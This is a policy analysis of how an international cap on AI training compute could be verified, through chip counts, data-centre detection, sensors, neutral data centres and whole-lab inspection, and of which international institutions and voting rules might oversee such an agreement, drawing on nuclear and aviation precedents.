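Counting chips to within 1% would help a lot in enforcing a cap of 10^27 FLOP, although 200,000 uncounted chips could still reach it in about five months. It would do almost nothing to enforce the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Newer training methods make enforcement harder. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic as nearly 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so a developer who could train entirely in 8-bit would need about half as many chips.

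These are upper limits, because a count can be 15% wrong without anyone having hidden 15% of the chips, and the chips in doubt would belong to many owners in many countries. But the stock of chips tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, a 1% error would cover 600,000 chips. At that rate, inspectors would have to cut their percentage error by two-thirds each year to keep the number of chips in doubt from growing.

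The same percentage error would also leave many more chips uncounted in the United States than in China. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the chips it tracked at the end of 2025, which would be about 14 million H100s. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter, gives a total of roughly 1.16 million for Chinese companies. A 1% error would leave out enough chips for 44 runs of 10^25 FLOP at the five American companies and for three such runs at the Chinese companies. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to insist on an accurate count, although having only five big owners to audit would help. The Chinese figure is less certain and may leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

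### Finding the data centres

Satellites can photograph large data centres and measure the heat they give off. Analysts can also examine electricity use, planning documents, news reports and sales of specialised cooling and power equipment. Governments can do most of this today without the other side's permission. The evidence shows where a data centre is and roughly how large it is, so governments can also use it to check the chip count.

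OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that into about 1.7 million H100s, or 1.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 3,200 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP need about 3.6 megawatts, which is as much as 3,000 American homes use but less than many factories do. The 200,000 chips in doubt would need about 220 megawatts, and a single site using that much power would be very hard to miss.

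Developers may not need to train large models in one place. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which companies learn to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues expect a well-hidden site to be hard to detect with satellites and inspections, so they treat both as supplements to stronger methods. But hiding a site takes unusual contractors and extra workers, any of whom might talk.

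Inspectors can make declared sites more trustworthy by visiting them during construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this at nuclear plants to check for hidden rooms or pipes.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

A data centre running at full power could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. Its pattern of power use often shows which, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty with the low cap, would have inspectors start by telling the two apart. This distinction is too crude to enforce a rule about how a model was trained or what it can do.

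Some chips could produce evidence of how they are used. A chip with secure boot runs only approved basic software, which could sign a record of the code and data that went into each job and the model that came out. Another chip feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data so that both see the result but neither sees the other's data. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tested it with Anthropic.

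Baker and colleagues doubt that today's versions would withstand an attack by a determined government. In 2024 researchers found 55 weaknesses in the equivalent security technologies of Intel and AMD. Engineers can rarely repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each country would also have to trust chips that its rival's companies may have designed.

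Inspectors could avoid this by attaching their own devices. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, and a sensor records the chips' power use or temperature. Such devices can be simple enough for both sides to take apart and examine. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install them within several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are less hopeful, because the most thorough taps would require changes to proprietary equipment, and precise measurement could need one sensor for every chip.

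Inspectors can confirm that a declared training run happened by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies at random, redo the training between them on their own computers, and check whether the result roughly matches the later copy. A developer might be able to forge copies that pass this check, so inspectors need further tests for forgery.

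All of this exposes secrets unless the checking happens somewhere that neither side controls. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together:

1. As the developer's computers work, they produce short codes that fix the data without revealing it. Nobody can change the data later without the code ceasing to match.
2. The developer sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre.
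3. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes.
4. They run the inspectors' tests, which can themselves stay secret from the developer.
5. Only the results leave the building.

Nobody has built such a centre. In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. There is little sign that this effort has started. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. By comparison, Epoch expected annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Fist and colleagues still listed faster development of verification technology among the things the United States should do. If serious work began at the end of 2026, governments could verify these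 rules by the end of 2031, according to the five-year estimate.

### Looking for undeclared work

A company could run a banned project inside a declared data centre. To find it, inspectors estimate the total work the chips did from their power use, subtract the work the company declared, and ask about the rest. If they can account for all but 5% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remainder equals the work of 5,000 chips. Over 90 days that is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds a cap of 10^25 but is well below 10^26. Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors suit agreements that can tolerate considerable uncertainty.

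Inspectors can also check whether a company's declarations match its accounts and are plausible. For example, they should question an AI company that says it used $1 billion worth of computing on weather forecasts.

One possible safeguard against hidden data centres is a lock that slows chips down unless they regularly receive permission to run. Whoever grants the permission could also switch off another country's data centres, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Nobody has yet made a lock of this kind that a state couldn't break.

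The methods governments could use soonest rely on people. Staff can report violations through a protected channel, inspectors can interview them on a narrow list of subjects, and intelligence agencies can look for leaks. Large models have needed many staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people know of a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 30 people, it falls to 26%. A government that chose and watched those 30 carefully could lower the chance further.

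Automated AI research weakens personnel checks, because a company that uses AI to do the work of hundreds of engineers has fewer people who might report a violation. Harack and colleagues value these checks as a second source of evidence but would not let an agreement depend on them alone.

Baker and colleagues' "six layers" are chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each could in principle verify a rule without the others. If three of them each had an independent 60% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 94% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a government that controls the chip designers, the data centres and the staff can work against several layers at once.

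### Whether new technology is a prerequisite

In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja argue that nobody needs to wait for this equipment. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already record what their staff and chips are doing, so the main step would be giving inspectors permission to read those records. AI systems could help search them.

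Inspectors with this access could enforce detailed rules. They could check whether the jobs using the most compute were capabilities research, limit how long AI agents may work unsupervised, or stop an agent from starting a training run. They could also measure how much a round of post-training had improved a model, and allow safety training while blocking work on general abilities. These inspectors would be like embedded evaluators, except that they would work for a rival government and see more.

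Others think governments will refuse such exposure until better tools exist. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents verification technology as the way for the two countries to slow down without naive trust. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could spare governments and companies from revealing their secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that preventing leaks that threatened security was politically crucial in past arms control.

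Choussat and Khoja reply that AI secrets leak anyway. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a determined state can bribe staff or break into networks. ChinaTalk's estimates give this some support, since they put Chinese developers closer behind than their shortage of compute alone would predict. A lack of secret methods therefore doesn't seem to be what holds them back. But theft is slow, incomplete and illegal, and someone who could read every log would miss very little.

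Some of the secrets are also more dangerous than training methods. When Anthropic's Mythos was finding unknown weaknesses in every major operating system, the company's logs presumably listed them. A Chinese inspector with full access could have read that list before anyone fixed the software, and an American inspector in Hangzhou might one day find a similar one. Full access would also expose any military and intelligence work done on the same computers. Anthropic has withheld evidence from publication even after an American nonprofit reviewed it, so it would probably admit Chinese inspectors only if the law required it.

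Governments could restrict inspectors' access. Inspectors might come from neutral countries, work in isolated rooms, or use AI auditors whose memory the company can wipe afterwards. Each of these measures protects secrets but reduces what inspectors can find out.

Neither side of the dispute has a complete way to detect hidden sites. Inspectors inside OpenAI cannot detect a laboratory elsewhere that they don't know about, and Epoch estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Choussat and Khoja therefore add chip records, satellite images and electricity data to their plan. These would probably reveal a secret project large enough to rival the leading companies, but they could miss a run of 10^25 FLOP. The privacy-preserving tools also miss hidden sites, because a sensor measures only the chips it is attached to.

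Algorithmic research is even harder to monitor. A group of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty would leave outside monitored sites, can perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, enough for 500 small experiments of 10^20 FLOP each. Work of this size would fall within the sensors' margin of error, and Baker and colleagues leave it out of their scope. Whole-lab inspection works better inside a known company, because inspectors can read the code and ask researchers what they are working on, but it fails if the researchers move to a university or a military institute. The draft treaty combines legal bans with several kinds of checking, but an idea that someone tests secretly on a few chips may never be discovered.

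Two governments frightened enough of AI to open their laboratories to each other could check compliance without new technology. They would need new technology if they were worried about AI but more worried about exposing their secrets, which better describes the US and Chinese governments in December 2026. Finding human inspectors would also take time, because each country would need people who understand frontier AI, read the other's language and can keep up with several companies at once.

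### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The IAEA aims to detect when a "significant quantity" of nuclear material goes missing, which is roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The agency also sets a time limit based on how quickly a country could turn the material into a weapon. Its traditional goals are to detect a diversion within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses what each of the agency's methods offers for AI.

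For AI, the significant quantity would be the number of chips that could complete a banned run before anyone noticed, which depends on the time limit. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 3,200 chips 90 days, but 9,600 chips can finish it in 30 days and 100,000 in three. Inspectors would therefore have to notice 9,600 missing chips if they visited once a month, or 3,200 if they visited every three months. Visits alone would not be enough at the largest data centres.

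The number of chips inspectors must look for also falls as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, the 3,200 chips become about 120 after three years, whereas a bomb will still take eight kilograms of plutonium in ten years' time. Someone who has the plutonium also still has to build the bomb, but a developer can use and copy a model as soon as the training run finishes, so AI inspectors need to find the violation before then.

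The 1% problem also arises in nuclear accounting. A large plant may separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore supplements measurement at such plants with cameras, seals and on-site inspectors, much as AI inspectors would have to do under a low cap.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst failure was missing Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors visited regularly through the 1980s and confirmed the stocks Iraq had declared, but they discovered the large undeclared programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors broader access and lets them take environmental samples. Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, but an AI training run leaves no such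 trace, so an inspector who reaches a hidden data centre after someone has wiped the machines may learn very little.

### How missile inspectors protected secrets

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other until 2001. Each could visit the other's declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Each also kept up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants.

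These resident inspectors stayed at the gates. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk built the SS-25, a permitted missile with one stage that closely resembled a stage of the banned SS-20. When a container large enough to hold an SS-20 left the plant, the Americans could X-ray part of it. The image showed enough to tell the two missiles apart without revealing the whole design. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible, which suggests that verification tools can create new political options as well as help carry out existing ones.

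Choussat and Khoja compare whole-lab inspection to the later inspections in which American and Russian teams visited each other's bases and counted warheads. Those visits show that rivals will admit inspectors to very sensitive places. But the inspectors counted covered objects and did not see how a warhead works, whereas whole-lab inspectors would read the equivalent of the design documents. The neutral data centre is more like the X-ray at Votkinsk.

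The INF Treaty was also easier to check than a cap because it banned the missiles it covered outright. A single SS-20 anywhere was enough to show a violation, which isn't true of a single AI chip. Even so, inspections did not settle the dispute that ended the treaty. They had stopped long before 2014, when the United States used its own intelligence to publicly accuse Russia of testing a banned missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

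### How much confidence is enough

A government in the two-country example slows down if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too, and moderate checks can be enough to raise its confidence above that level. Suppose it starts at 40%. If inspectors who would catch 70% of violations find none, its confidence should rise to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), or about 69%. Checks that catch just over a third of violations would be enough to raise it above 50%. A government that also starts at 40% but considers the technology less dangerous, and so needs 83% confidence, would want checks that catch about 87%.

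Inspectors are more likely to catch a violation the longer it lasts. If they have a 20% chance of noticing a violation in any month, they will notice a three-month training run about half the time and a year-long secret project 93% of the time. A rule that takes years to break profitably can therefore work with weaker checks than one that a single short run could defeat.

Inspectors also have to avoid false accusations. If they examine 1,000 data centres a year and wrongly suspect 1% of the honest ones, they will raise about ten false alarms. If only one of the 1,000 is cheating and they have a 90% chance of catching it, about one alarm in 12 will be genuine. If they then give each suspect a second, independent check of the same quality, nearly nine in ten of the alarms it confirms will be genuine. An agreement therefore needs a way to recheck suspects before anyone makes a public accusation.

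The evidence needed varies a great deal from one rule to another:

| Rule | Smallest violation inspectors must find | Main checks | Possible at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tests before release | One untested model on sale | Repeating the tests | Yes |
| Cap of 10^27 FLOP | About 320,000 chips for 90 days | Chip records, satellites, intelligence | Largely, if chipmakers open their records |
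| Cap of 10^25 FLOP | About 3,200 chips for 90 days | The same, plus monitoring inside data centres | Only with inspectors on site, and with some risk of hidden sites |
| Cap of 10^24 FLOP | About 320 chips for 90 days | Close monitoring of small sites | Not with much confidence |
| Limit on automated AI R&D | One company's internal work | Inspectors inside companies | Yes at known companies, if governments accept the exposure |
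| Ban on some algorithmic research | A few people with a few chips | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Only weakly |

Governments could start with a high cap and lower it as their tools for checking compliance improve. But algorithms would improve in the meantime. If they became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^27 FLOP after five years would achieve as much as one with 243 times the compute at the start. Governments that expect dangerous models sooner than that would have to either let foreign inspectors into their companies, where they might see secrets, or accept a lower cap that they cannot fully check.

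## Choosing the international body and its powers

Two countries can carry out an agreement without founding a permanent organisation. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union used their own inspectors and settled disputes in a joint commission that met when either side asked. A permanent body is more useful when many countries join, when technical rules need regular revision, or when neither side will admit the other's inspectors. The members and powers it needs depend on what its founders want it to do.

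### Which tasks need which countries

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorted global problems by whose effort decides the result. His book is not about AI, so the last two columns here apply his categories to a subject he did not discuss:

| Kind of problem | Barrett's example | AI task | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort: one strong effort is enough for everyone | Diverting an asteroid | Finding flaws in widely used software; research on controlling AI | One capable country or group, if it shares the results |
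| Weakest link: the least careful participant decides the result | Eradicating a disease | Guarding the weights of dangerous models | Every country that holds such a model |
| Aggregate effort: contributions add up | Cutting greenhouse gases | Reducing AI-assisted fraud | Most large countries |
| Mutual restraint: each holds back if the others do | Not testing nuclear weapons | Capping training; slowing automated AI R&D | Every country that could win by cheating |
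| Coordination: everyone gains by doing things the same way | Standards for measuring time | Test methods and formats for incident reports | Any group that wants to start |

AI tasks don't fit the categories perfectly. Suppose ten laboratories each hold a dangerous model, and each has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 18%. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.1% and the tenth does nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. Precautions by only some laboratories therefore help a lot at first, but the tenth laboratory then accounts for most of the remaining risk.

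A slowdown requires mutual restraint, and at the end of 2026 the countries that could win by cheating are the United States and China. That may change if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year. A result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 1.2 × 10^24 in four years, which 400 chips could supply in 90 days. Dozens of countries could undermine an agreement between two by then, so the founders should decide early how others can join.

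The kind of cooperation a task needs can also change partway through. Discovering a reliable way to control advanced AI takes only a single best effort, since one research group might do it. But if the method makes models slower or more expensive, getting every developer to use it requires mutual restraint.

### Four model institutions

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) grouped a list of functions into four possible institutions. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models such institutions would oversee.

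The proposed Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science and have no power over anyone. It resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but a recent assessment by that panel drew on 14,000 papers, and there was far less research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also push the experts towards convenient findings. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel now do much of the scientific assessment intended for the commission.

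The Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps check compliance. Checks could range from self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of data centres. A middle option is to review each country's rules and regulators, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. Many countries follow that body's standards without being full members because they think doing so is in their interest. A large membership makes standard-setting slow. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of frontier countries may have to deal with urgent risks first, though this could make it harder to recruit others later.

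A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. It could also offer access as a reward for accepting limits. But a model that can repair the software of one country's power grid can probably attack another's, so the most useful models would also be the most dangerous to share. Poor countries may also lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses they need to benefit.

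The fourth institution, an AI Safety Project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. Companies would worry about their models being copied, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the labs building frontier models. Some of the research needs a model's weights but could use an older model, which would make access easier to negotiate.

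Only the governance organisation could run a slowdown. The Collaborative might give smaller countries a reason to accept one.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. The organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country has the laws and staff to apply them. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager's group suggests a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

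The model comes partly from aviation, where countries can refuse flights from places with poor safety oversight. An organisation that deals only with regulators can stay small and doesn't need access to companies' secrets, which should appeal to both the US and Chinese governments. But a government with excellent laws could quietly let a favoured company ignore them, and the scheme doesn't cover military AI.

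The United States would have trouble qualifying in December 2026 because it has no general power to stop a training run. But other countries could hardly refuse to certify it, since refusing would cut them off from most of the world's best models.

### Membership in return for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a system that countries would join mainly to get access to chips. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards, monitor whether countries apply them, and help share the benefits of AI. It could grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with joint tests and later trying out data centre inspections. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Members would first number and register each chip, then track who holds it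 and audit chips at random.

Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the reward for joining shrinks as China builds up its own chipmakers. Belfield also concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

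Belfield's third international institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. They would begin with a pilot project, absorb the remaining projects later, and leave agreements with adversaries for the final phase. He estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment, which he expected almost no company could afford. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so the case for joint training depends more on safety than on cost.

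Belfield argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and more secure than one run by a single state or company. But it would also give China a strong reason to speed up, because China would face one well-funded opponent instead of several competing companies.

### One laboratory or a few shared data centres

Several proposals would allow the most powerful training runs only in a single international laboratory. Among those Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require this for runs above 10^24 FLOP, and Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors would require it above a "tolerable" level of risk. Compliance would be easier to check, because any large run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But the world's most dangerous models would be in one place, where a thief could steal them or a director could keep control of them by refusing to step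 down.

In a milder version, companies would keep their own research staff and models but do their largest training runs in a few data centres that several governments monitor together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty goes partway towards this by requiring all but small groups of chips to be kept in monitored facilities. Companies would still pay for the chips, so the public cost would be far lower than for a joint laboratory. But a host government could seize a data centre on its territory, so the founders would probably have to spread the sites among rivals and neutral countries.

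Rival powers have agreed to build a joint research facility before. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed an international fusion project in 1985, and seven partners, including the United States, Russia and China, signed the agreement to build the ITER reactor in 2006. The reactor is still under construction in southern France. Fusion offered nobody a quick military or commercial advantage, so the partners could share it more easily and tolerate the delay.

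The costs in this table are rough comparisons with existing bodies, not figures from the proposals:

| Proposal | Powers | Members | Public cost per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assesses evidence | Nearly all countries | Tens of millions of dollars at most | Political pressure on experts |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Sets standards, may monitor | Frontier countries first | $100 million to $1 billion | Slow to agree on standards |
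| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buys, builds and distributes AI | Donors and countries with little access | Billions | May spread dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Conducts research | Willing governments and companies | $1 billion to $2 billion | Needs companies' models |
| Certification of countries | Approves national regulation | Any country, but needs large markets | About $100 million | Relies on honest regulators |
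| International AI Agency | Sets safeguards, monitors, later inspects | As many countries as possible | Hundreds of millions | Access depends on consent |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Decides who may import chips | Chipmaking countries and their customers | Small, apart from lost sales | China's own chips |
| Allied partnership | Trains frontier models | The United States and allies | Tens of billions or more | May intensify the race |
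| International laboratory | Sole right to the largest training runs | At least the United States and China | Tens of billions or more | Concentrates power |
| Jointly monitored data centres | Monitor the largest training runs | At least the United States and China | Hundreds of millions | Hosts can seize sites |

### What exists in December 2026

No international body can yet enter a company's data centre without permission or order it to stop a training run.

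In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers once a year alongside other UN events, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. Every UN member can take part, so officials from a small country can question American and Chinese officials in the same room. The Dialogue makes no binding rules and does not cover military AI.

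The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) is a binding treaty that countries outside Europe can also join, though China took no part in the negotiations. It requires governments to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It doesn't cover national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. A company could therefore automate its AI research in-house with few restrictions under the convention.

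China has its own project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. By August it had 37 members, mostly in Asia and Africa, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). WAICO's priorities are building up developing countries' AI skills, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of post-Soviet countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source AI, and does not include inspection among them.

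WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai, and China is the only member with companies near the frontier. SESEC considers it an open question whether the other members will have real influence or end up adopting Chinese standards. That depends partly on the voting rules, which Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, expects to cause some problems early on. Two-thirds of the members must attend a Council session, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 could hold a session and 18 votes could carry a decision, so fewer than half the members could decide for all of them.

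In November, China became the first member to ratify the WAICO agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counts 38 founding members and says the organisation is still preparing to become fully operational. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so WAICO's legal status in early December is unclear.

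The AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi have been the most flexible of these forums. The first commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and at the second, 16 companies promised to publish safety policies. But each host sets its own agenda, and the summits have no permanent staff to check whether participants kept their earlier promises. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

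### How the nuclear and aviation agencies began

Most proposals for an AI agency borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

| | IAEA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953; agency in July 1957 | Conference in November 1944; provisional body in June 1945; permanent body in April 1947 |
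| Budget | A little over €400 million a year | Somewhat over 100 million Canadian dollars a year |
| Staff | About 2,500 | Several hundred |
| Governing body | Board of 35, with places for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology | Council of 36, with places for the main aviation countries |
| Voting | Simple majority on most matters, two-thirds on the budget; no veto | Simple majority on most matters, two-thirds for a new standard; no veto |
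| Right of access | Under a separate agreement with each country | Audits of national regulators, by agreement; no power to ground aircraft |

The IAEA and ICAO gained their most useful powers long after they opened. IAEA inspectors made their first visit in 1962, and they could check all of a country's declared nuclear material only under agreements that followed the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty. ICAO made its safety audits compulsory in 1999. An AI agency that took this long to gain access would do little to help a slowdown in the next few years, so its founders would have to write inspection into the first agreement.

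The nuclear rules also treat countries differently. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. If an AI agency gave the leading AI powers the same exemption, the countries that build frontier models could choose which of their sites it inspected.

Not every powerful country has to join at the start. The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, and other countries still benefited from common rules for flying between their airports. Setting those rules was largely a coordination problem, but a cap on training could not last long without the United States or China.

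ICAO has a good method for revising technical rules. When two-thirds of its Council adopts a standard, it takes effect unless a majority of member countries object, and a country that cannot comply must notify the others. An AI body could update its test methods the same way. This method would work poorly for revising a cap, because the cap would fail if countries could ignore it just by giving notice.

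The number of ratifications an agreement requires strongly affects how soon it comes into force. The IAEA's statute needed 18, including three from a list of five leading nuclear countries. The recent treaty on biodiversity in the high seas needed 60. Countries adopted it in June 2023, and the sixtieth ratification came in September 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *New era in ocean protection*. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* reports that the treaty's members will first meet in January 2027, 43 months after adoption. If AI algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run at a fixed compute cap could achieve after 43 months what would have taken about 50 times as much compute at the start.

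A slowdown agreement could instead take effect as soon as the United States and China ratified it. A provisional body could start even earlier, as ICAO's did six months after its founding conference ended.

### One body or several

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared AI with older areas of international law in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They think a central body could have more political power and would spare governments the cost of attending many separate meetings. It could also be slow and hard to reform, and it would have to choose between strict rules that keep countries out and weak rules that everyone accepts. With several bodies, a government can choose the one with the easiest rules, but it can also turn to another when one is deadlocked.

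Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue, and so far it has.

The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, also favoured cooperation in separate fields. It argued that practical achievements can move cooperation forward without a comprehensive agreement on principles.

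Barrett's categories suggest where to divide the work. Caps and inspections belong in the same body, because the people who revise a cap need to know what inspectors can detect. If there were two competing inspectorates, a government that disliked the findings of one could invite the other. Research, test methods and aid to poorer countries can go to other bodies. If the body that sets the cap also handled aid, a dispute over money could block an urgent vote on the cap.

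### Limiting what the body can do

A body with authority over the world's largest data centres would be worth capturing, and people could not escape its rule by moving to another country. Its founders could limit its powers and make it hard for any one government or official to take control.

The founders could start by listing what inspectors may examine and banning any other use of the information. For example, an inspector who counts chips does not need to read customers' messages. The founders should also decide who can extend the list, because officials who interpret their own mandate tend to stretch it. Requiring national parliaments to approve any extension would usefully slow the process.

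Using the most dangerous powers, such as disabling chips remotely, should require several people in different countries to act together. Suppose each controller has an independent 10% chance of being corrupted or coerced. If three of five controllers must agree, the chance that at least three are corrupted or coerced is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single controller. The real risk would be higher if one government could pressure several of them at once.

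Voting rules should depend on the decision. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to block it. This makes it hard for a suspected country's allies to prevent an inspection, although no member has ever demanded one. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets two-thirds of its members tighten its limits, provided majorities of both developing countries and the rest agree. An AI body could similarly require majorities of both the countries with frontier companies and those without.

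If the second group consists only of the United States and China, however, a majority requires both, so each could veto changes to the cap. They would probably insist on that veto anyway, but they would have less reason to insist on one over routine inspections.

Companies and governments also need somewhere to appeal the international body's decisions. The European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1952, could fine companies directly, and companies could challenge its decisions in an independent court. An AI appeals court might suspend a fine while it heard the case but leave an emergency stop order in force, since a training run could otherwise finish before the court ruled. It would need judges and lawyers cleared to see classified evidence.

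The Coal and Steel Community's treaty also had a fixed term of 50 years, and it expired in 2002. An AI body's powers should probably lapse much sooner unless its members renew them. The founders could have emergency orders lapse after weeks and the whole mandate after some years. Inspectors should still have to keep secrets after the mandate ends.

Governments can also capture a body through its budget. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and a large contributor can threaten to withhold its money. A levy of 0.05% on the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies are spending on AI chips and data centres would raise about $500 million, enough for an agency the size of the IAEA. The levy would make the body less dependent on any one government, but officials might become reluctant to limit an industry that pays their salaries.

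### What countries without frontier companies would gain

At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A country without frontier companies would benefit most immediately from information. Australia, for example, is outside the US-China incident channel. Members of a wider body could receive warnings as a right and ask for help with attacks they lack the staff to investigate.

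They could also influence which dangers the body tests for. American and Chinese testers might first test whether a model could be used to attack their own military networks, while other countries would want to know whether its safeguards work in Swahili or Bengali. If a Collaborative like the one Ho and colleagues describe existed, members could also bargain for affordable access to models.

Smaller countries can have influence when they vote together. allAfrica reports that 22 of the high seas treaty's 104 parties are African and that some of its decisions need a three-quarters majority. If six more African countries joined, the group could block such a vote. But allAfrica also warns that a seat does not guarantee influence, because small delegations cannot attend every parallel meeting. A few large economies used to negotiate important World Trade Organization texts in private and then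 present them to everyone else. In 1999 African ministers refused to accept the result, and the Seattle talks collapsed. Small countries could avoid some of these problems in an AI body by hiring a shared technical staff.

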